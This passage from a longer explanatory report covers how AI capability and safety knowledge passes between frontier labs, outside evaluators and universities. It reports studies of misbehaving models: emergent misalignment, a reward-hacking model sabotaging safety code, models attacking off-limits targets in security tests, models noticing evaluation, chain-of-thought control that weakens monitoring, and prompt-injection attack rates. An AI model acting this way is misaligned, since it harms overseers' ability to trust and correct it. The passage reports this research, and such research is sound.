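| Methods | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 1.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

In this invented example, computation accounts for two thirds of the total growth but none of the acceleration in year 5, because it grew exactly as fast that year as before. A regression on all five years would correctly attribute most of the progress to computation, but an inspector asking why progress sped up in year 5 would be right to look for another cause.

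The two studies also cover different periods. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured had begun.

Growth from methods has to speed up by more than the overall pace does. To double the overall pace, g, while growth from computation, g_C, stays the same, growth from methods, g_M, must rise by a factor of 2 + g_C/g_M, which is 6 in the example. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the full report, puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3 for Anthropic, which implies that methods previously contributed one to two times as much as computation.

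METR ruled out only faster growth in the amount of computation Anthropic used for training. Anthropic still used more computation each year. A laboratory could also speed up by giving its researchers more chips for experiments, which would show up as better methods.

### What AI assistance explains

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

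An 80% share of the acceleration is much less than 80% of the progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI. On this simple reading, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the current pace of 2, or 40% of current progress.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and contributes little by itself, although they saw early signs of more independent work. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

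Both remarks bear on where ideas come from. If code takes little effort to write, an engineer can test a method from a paper as easily as a colleague's suggestion, so a gain that METR credits to AI could come from a public idea that Anthropic would otherwise have left untested. New employees also bring methods from universities and competitors. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers can use models that nobody outside the company has, so the company's experiments may be multiplying faster than outside research. METR's published findings don't show which effect is larger.

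Staff reported much greater personal gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips to run it.

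Cotra argues that the 12-fold figure is plausible nonetheless. She assumes that progress in methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments:

rate of progress ∝ (labour × experiment computation)^½

If experiment computation stays the same, labour must become four to nine times as productive for methods to improve two to three times as fast. She raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The result depends heavily on the exponent on labour. For a 2.5-fold speedup in methods, an exponent of 0.7 would require a 3.7-fold gain in labour productivity, and an exponent of 0.3 would require a 21-fold gain, so the agreement with the polls could easily be a coincidence.

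### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including some on possible bottlenecks. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

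Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended them on the day of publication. He wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show others how to go faster and so increase the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, called this a trade-off, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

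METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But outsiders can't judge those interpretations for themselves, and they can't see METR's argument for crediting most of the acceleration to AI.

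McCandlish's safety argument has some force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing the details would make that harder if they would help every laboratory to speed up. But the same redactions would serve both commercial and safety purposes, so outsiders can't tell which purpose was decisive. Others could also check the evidence without publication. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would let officials examine it without necessarily handing it to rivals.

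An earlier Anthropic report shows that a public version can mislead. In August the company had published the report, on the risks of its models, and kept a longer version private. According to Brinsa, the public version put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

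The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic believes it knows things that would help its competitors. This fits the model of Arora and colleagues, in which a company loses profit when its research helps a rival. The redactions are poor evidence of how much this knowledge is worth, because Anthropic has to guess what its rivals know and could easily be protecting methods that OpenAI and Google discovered on their own. It also has good reason to remove anything doubtful, since redacting a useless detail does it very little harm, while revealing a useful one could harm it a lot.

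METR used "most informative" to describe how well the evidence answered its question about acceleration, which is little guide to the evidence's value to a competitor. Some of the missing material may not describe methods. METR examined internal test scores, forecasts for a future model and the division of computation between types of training. These would help a rival see which kinds of research are most productive, but every method involved could be a published one. The redactions therefore can't be used to estimate how much of Anthropic's progress comes from private ideas. In October, Anthropic announced narrower redaction rights for a separate METR team, but even these cover certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

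### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post by Jakub Pachocki that contains its internal pretraining figures. OpenAI reports them as log-perplexity on text that the model has not been trained on:

log-perplexity = −(1/n)·Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

The sum covers all n tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the score. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, and the scores are low partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

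| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The last two columns follow from the first, and "typical" means the geometric mean. Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

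The size of these improvements is hard to judge because nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to the model at 0.76, but Mowshowitz points out that everything else was improving at the same time, so the score may not be the cause. Reasoning models also get much better results by writing out their steps, which doesn't lower perplexity.

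OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's current acceleration. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, while METR's benchmarks also reflect post-training. The companies may also differ. Both attributions are judgements, and OpenAI gives its own in a footnote without a breakdown.

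"Long-term research" suggests that some of the gains came from work OpenAI had pursued for years, which fits the view that laboratories depend on their own experiments. That work could still have built on published ideas, because a team can spend years making a public method work at scale. Moonshot and DeepSeek did this with Muon in less time. Pachocki also notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and he thinks AI could find many such insights in pretraining as soon as 2027. Rivals could easily copy simple insights, so a laboratory would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

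Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,200 tokens and scores 0.75 per token, while another splits it into 1,000 and scores 0.90. Both have predicted the whole text equally well, because each total is 900. If the newer tokeniser produces fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve would miss some of the progress after GPT-4. The effect may be small for code, and Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the shape.

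### Microsoft's score

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that a new Microsoft model, MAI-2 Base, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. He described this as roughly similar to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI. For other companies, Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, so that scores can be compared across different tokenisers.

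The score is weak evidence that an outsider can come close to OpenAI with published methods, because Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and has been its close partner for years. Microsoft AI cited public work for most of the architecture of its earlier MAI-Thinking-1, so a similar design that came close to OpenAI's would be stronger evidence if Microsoft had worked independently. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test data "a special case", and since the data come from OpenAI's internal codebase, Microsoft evidently has access to at least some material that other rivals lack.

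That access does not prove that Microsoft used OpenAI's methods, because a company can test a model on a partner's code without learning how the partner trains its models. But the score does not separate the effects of published methods, Microsoft's own research and anything it learned from OpenAI. Microsoft had also matched only an earlier OpenAI model, well behind OpenAI's best, which scored 0.76.

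### Pressure on Anthropic to publish, and its prospectus

After OpenAI's release, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin argued that such figures can't be very commercially sensitive if a direct competitor is willing to publish them. He suspects that METR's full report contains the equivalent figures for Anthropic, though he has no inside information. OpenAI's decision weakens the case for hiding scores but does little to weaken the case for hiding methods, because rivals can learn from a score how far ahead a company is without learning how it got there. Pachocki wrote that publishing even the scores took some consideration, since they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

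Anthropic may also have a legal reason to keep quiet. It was selling shares to the public for the first time in November, and Mowshowitz notes that American securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December. Investors could ask why the prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, left out an important figure, and could challenge the choices behind it. If lawyers influenced what Anthropic withheld, its silence is even weaker evidence that it has a valuable secret.

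Cotra reports that, according to its prospectus, Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The policy defines this as AI plausibly causing progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met the threshold. The prospectus also states that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines."

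Both statements are legal disclosures. A company that sells shares can be liable for misleading investors, so it warns them of events that might happen and disclaims promises they might otherwise infer. Anthropic could safely write "may imminently meet" whether it was a week or a year from the threshold. METR's estimate, despite its redactions, is better evidence of the actual pace.

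## How safety research travels in and out of the laboratories

A laboratory usually has less to lose by publishing a safety finding than by publishing a cheaper way to train models. A rival wins few customers by stopping its chatbot from giving dangerous advice, and an accident at one company can bring regulation for all of them. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

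Findings about how models go wrong, and tests for those failures, have passed between the laboratories and outsiders within months, but the laboratories keep most details of their safety training private.

### Who writes the safety papers that others cite

Of the 9,439 generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, 1,178 concern safety or reliability. Such papers make up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for this work than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind wrote more of these papers than any university did. OpenAI's lead is probably larger than it appears in the data, which omit its heavily cited 2022 paper on learning from human feedback.

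The companies' cited safety work is mostly about alignment and about testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias comes mainly from universities. To see who studies risks that arise once people use a model, the team searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
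| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring and advertising | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these make up about 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although both had already led to lawsuits.

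Accuracy is the exception, with universities writing only 1.2 papers for every company paper, compared with 2.3 overall. A chatbot that invents facts is a worse product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. That fits the explanation Strauss and colleagues favour, that commercial incentives shape what companies study. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention to the model itself and away from its uses.

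The keyword search is crude, and would miss a medical paper on chatbots that recommend the wrong drug dose unless its title or abstract contained a word such as "hospital" or "clinician". But the team classified only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research, so safety in these areas gets even less attention than the table suggests.

The study also excludes system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Some of the missing work is in these reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for emotional reliance, self-harm and errors in medical answers. It measures factual errors on real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong. Outsiders can read the scores but can't repeat that test or build a similar one, because they don't have the conversations.

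### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, working outside the frontier laboratories, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a model answering coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, for instance saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the model trained on those examples stayed well behaved. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

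The team could run this experiment because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, but only OpenAI's own researchers could look inside GPT-4o. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into simpler, often interpretable features. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. The same month, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, so other outsiders could study its causes without a laboratory's help.

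Anthropic followed in November with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic gave a model information about these exploits, then trained it on coding tasks from its real training programme. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Outsiders could not have done this experiment because the training tasks are private.

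One remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which researchers tell the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats during training, but it doesn't misbehave more widely. The instruction works much like the security class in the original study. Daniel Tan, who co-wrote that study, had published tests of the technique with other colleagues in October. Anthropic said it was using the technique to train Claude.

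An outside finding therefore took about nine months to help change how a frontier laboratory trains its models. Anthropic had been studying reward hacking since at least 2024 and might have noticed the effect anyway. But it borrowed the name "emergent misalignment", and its remedy closely matches the outsiders' control experiment.

### The outside work in one system card

ExploitGym, which OpenAI describes as an academic benchmark, measures whether a model can break into computer systems and capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI adapted it to test restraint by taking some of the hardest problems and placing a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately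 in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually hard tasks and is limited evidence about anything else.

ExploitGym is not among the card's 13 references. OpenAI wrote six of them, on health, automated attacks and monitoring. Outside authors wrote the other seven, two of them with OpenAI staff.

OpenAI directly uses at least two of the seven. One is a 2026 paper by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues that introduced CoT-Control, which tests whether a model can manipulate its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The other is LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, which includes the laboratory-protocol questions that OpenAI adapted for its biology tests. Four more are general benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. CoT-Control takes its questions from existing benchmarks,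 and OpenAI lists these four right after it, probably as the source of those questions. The last is a 2025 position paper in which Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should preserve readable chains of thought. It contains no test, so it counts as a mention.

That makes six outside works used and one mentioned. All six are tests or sources of test questions, and none is a method for training a model to be safer. The references also understate how much testing came from outside, because they include nothing for Gray Swan, Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Apollo Research and AISI ran their own tests. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems, supplied 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, these attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time,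 compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside advice can also reach a laboratory without leaving a citation. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to be dangerous, to see how much harm a malicious user could do with it. Repeating this work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method instead. OpenAI says that their feedback changed the final procedure, and that it recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others. Studies of capability research lack this kind of record of rejected outside ideas.

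### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down. A simulated robot learned to backflip after people compared about 900 pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked better in each.

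For language models, the method first trains a reward model, r, on pairs of answers to the same prompt x. If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 2 in reward corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximise

average reward − β·KL(π, π₀)

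where KL measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving.

In a March 2022 paper, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic published its own version a month later and released the human comparisons it had collected.

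In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that the separate reward model was unnecessary. The best possible π for a given reward is proportional to π₀·exp(r/β). Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the comparisons can train the language model directly, by minimising

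−log σ(β·log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β·log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)))

University researchers called their method direct preference optimisation, and one of their experiments used comparisons released by Anthropic. In July 2024 Meta reported using the method to train Llama 3. Over seven years, a safety idea had moved from two laboratories to a university and then to a third company, with a public document at each step.

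### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, a tool for finding bad behaviour in models, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An "auditor" model then converses with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools, and a third model scores the conversation. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK's AISI.

By September 2026 AISI was using an internal version, Inspect Petri, to test OpenAI's Astra, with results reported in OpenAI's system card. AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how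 much this affected its behaviour.

OpenAI thus published an unflattering result about its own model from Petri, a tool that its direct competitor Anthropic had developed. Few, if any, capability methods seem to have been shared so openly between the two companies. Petri was easy to share because it works on any model that can hold a conversation, and its users learn nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude.

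### What stays inside

Buck Shlegeris, who estimated that a job inside a laboratory is worth about two and a half months of foresight, names character training as a central example of what outsiders can't see. This training gives a chatbot its personality and values. The companies publish their aims, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution, but say much less about how they train models to meet them. OpenAI describes Astra's alignment training in one short paragraph. It says the model works through a large and varied set of examples of the Model Spec's principles, but doesn't give the algorithm, the number of examples or the stage of training.

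In November 2025, Sharan Maiya and colleagues published what they described as the first open implementation of character training, which they used to give 11 different personas to three open-weight models. Co-author Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic, but the paper doesn't establish how closely its method resembles the one used for Claude.

Shlegeris also thinks it could matter a good deal how laboratories combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. He is concerned about scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing cooperative. If a laboratory teaches a model to solve hard coding problems and only afterwards trains it to be honest, a model that picked up a bad goal in the first stage might learn to hide it in the second. If the laboratory mixes the two kinds of training from the start, the bad goal may never form, or may form differently.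 An outsider studying this has to guess which arrangement laboratories use, and a careful experiment on the wrong one could be useless.

The chain of thought poses a similar problem. Developers read it to catch bad intentions, so they want it to be an honest record. But the same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so training that penalises bad text in the answer might also teach the model to leave such text out of its reasoning. Shlegeris would like to know how strong this pressure is in the best models. The question is more urgent given OpenAI's finding that, in reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and is still investigating why this control grew during reinforcement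 learning. This doesn't rule out indirect pressure from training on the answer, which only someone with the training records could check.

Access also differs from one tester to the next. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It had never been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. At one high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test. Given this and the short testing time, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

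Shlegeris thinks he currently learns enough from outside the laboratories to make reasonable decisions, despite the missing details. He expects that to change if AI starts to speed up research dramatically, because companies may then be at their most secretive. Laws could force companies to disclose some information. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

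### When publication helps the defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, examined the case for secrecy. Publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent misuse, and the paper describes what determines who gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain more if publication brings many more people to work on a solution, a good solution exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it at low cost.

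Computer security often meets these conditions. A researcher finds a flaw in a program, the maker writes a fix, and millions of machines install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers had adopted the security field's preference for disclosure without checking whether the conditions held for AI. If a paper explains how to generate convincing fake messages, there is no equivalent fix to distribute to the people who will receive them.

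By this account, publishing *Emergent Misalignment* was an easy decision. Someone who wants a malicious model can already train one on malicious text, so the paper gave attackers little help. The defenders who most needed it were a few laboratories with large research teams, and at least two of them soon produced remedies. Publishing a new way to get around a model's safeguards is a harder decision, because a company can fix a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

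A published safety test can end up in the next model's training data, a problem the 2020 paper did not have to consider. The model may then do well because it recognises the test. Strauss and colleagues make this objection to public benchmarks in general. OpenAI avoided the problem with several of Astra's alignment tests by building them after training had finished, but it would have to keep those tests secret or replace them to avoid it again.

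### Do safety papers speed up capabilities?

Some safety researchers worry that publishing their own work helps laboratories build dangerous systems sooner. The usual example is human feedback, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought a rush of money and competition into the field. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger, which shows how much commercial value a method developed for safety can have.

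Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that RLHF research probably had a small effect on the overall pace of AI, because developers would soon have made chatbots nearly as useful by simpler means, such as training them to imitate good answers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the laboratories would have come to possess the knowledge anyway. He also argued that safety researchers needed a working basic method before they could study the harder problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors.

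The reply is plausible about the technique but weaker about timing. Even if another method would have produced a similar chatbot a year later, the extra year could have greatly helped people prepare for the consequences. But chips and models would have kept improving during that year, so the first popular chatbot might have been more capable and come as a bigger shock. Nobody can test which effect would have been larger.

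Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed in 2022 that safety research should improve safety relative to general capability. This rule is hard to apply because the two often rise together. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that several supposed measures of safety mostly tracked ability. A paper that improves such a score may really be capability research. Inoculation prompting seems to meet the rule better, since it changes what a model learns from cheating without making the model better at the task.

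### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can learn about safety practices that no paper describes, so the terms on which they publish affect how far that knowledge spreads. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In September, Dario Amodei said that evaluators working inside the companies should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence".

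The negotiations did not immediately match those statements. Reuters' October article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened, according to one of them.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

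Both positions leave the companies considerable power, because a fact about how a model was trained can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Anthropic, for example, removed key evidence from METR's November report. But the companies do have methods to protect, and they fear that evaluators could carry them to a rival, as a new employee might. Reuters reports that they discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second rule would also slow the spread of good safety practice, since a person who has seen several laboratories is most likely to notice that one has solved a problem the others still have.

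Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and said that, apart from the redactions, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had not wanted to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

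On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

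These terms are better than a right to approve the whole text, but critics object that the evaluators see too little. METR will examine a single large reinforcement learning run, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI called this narrower than what METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September.

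OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get model checkpoints, source code and training data where their task requires it. System cards give outsiders much less. How much other laboratories and academics can learn from the evaluators' access will depend on what OpenAI agrees to leave in the reports.
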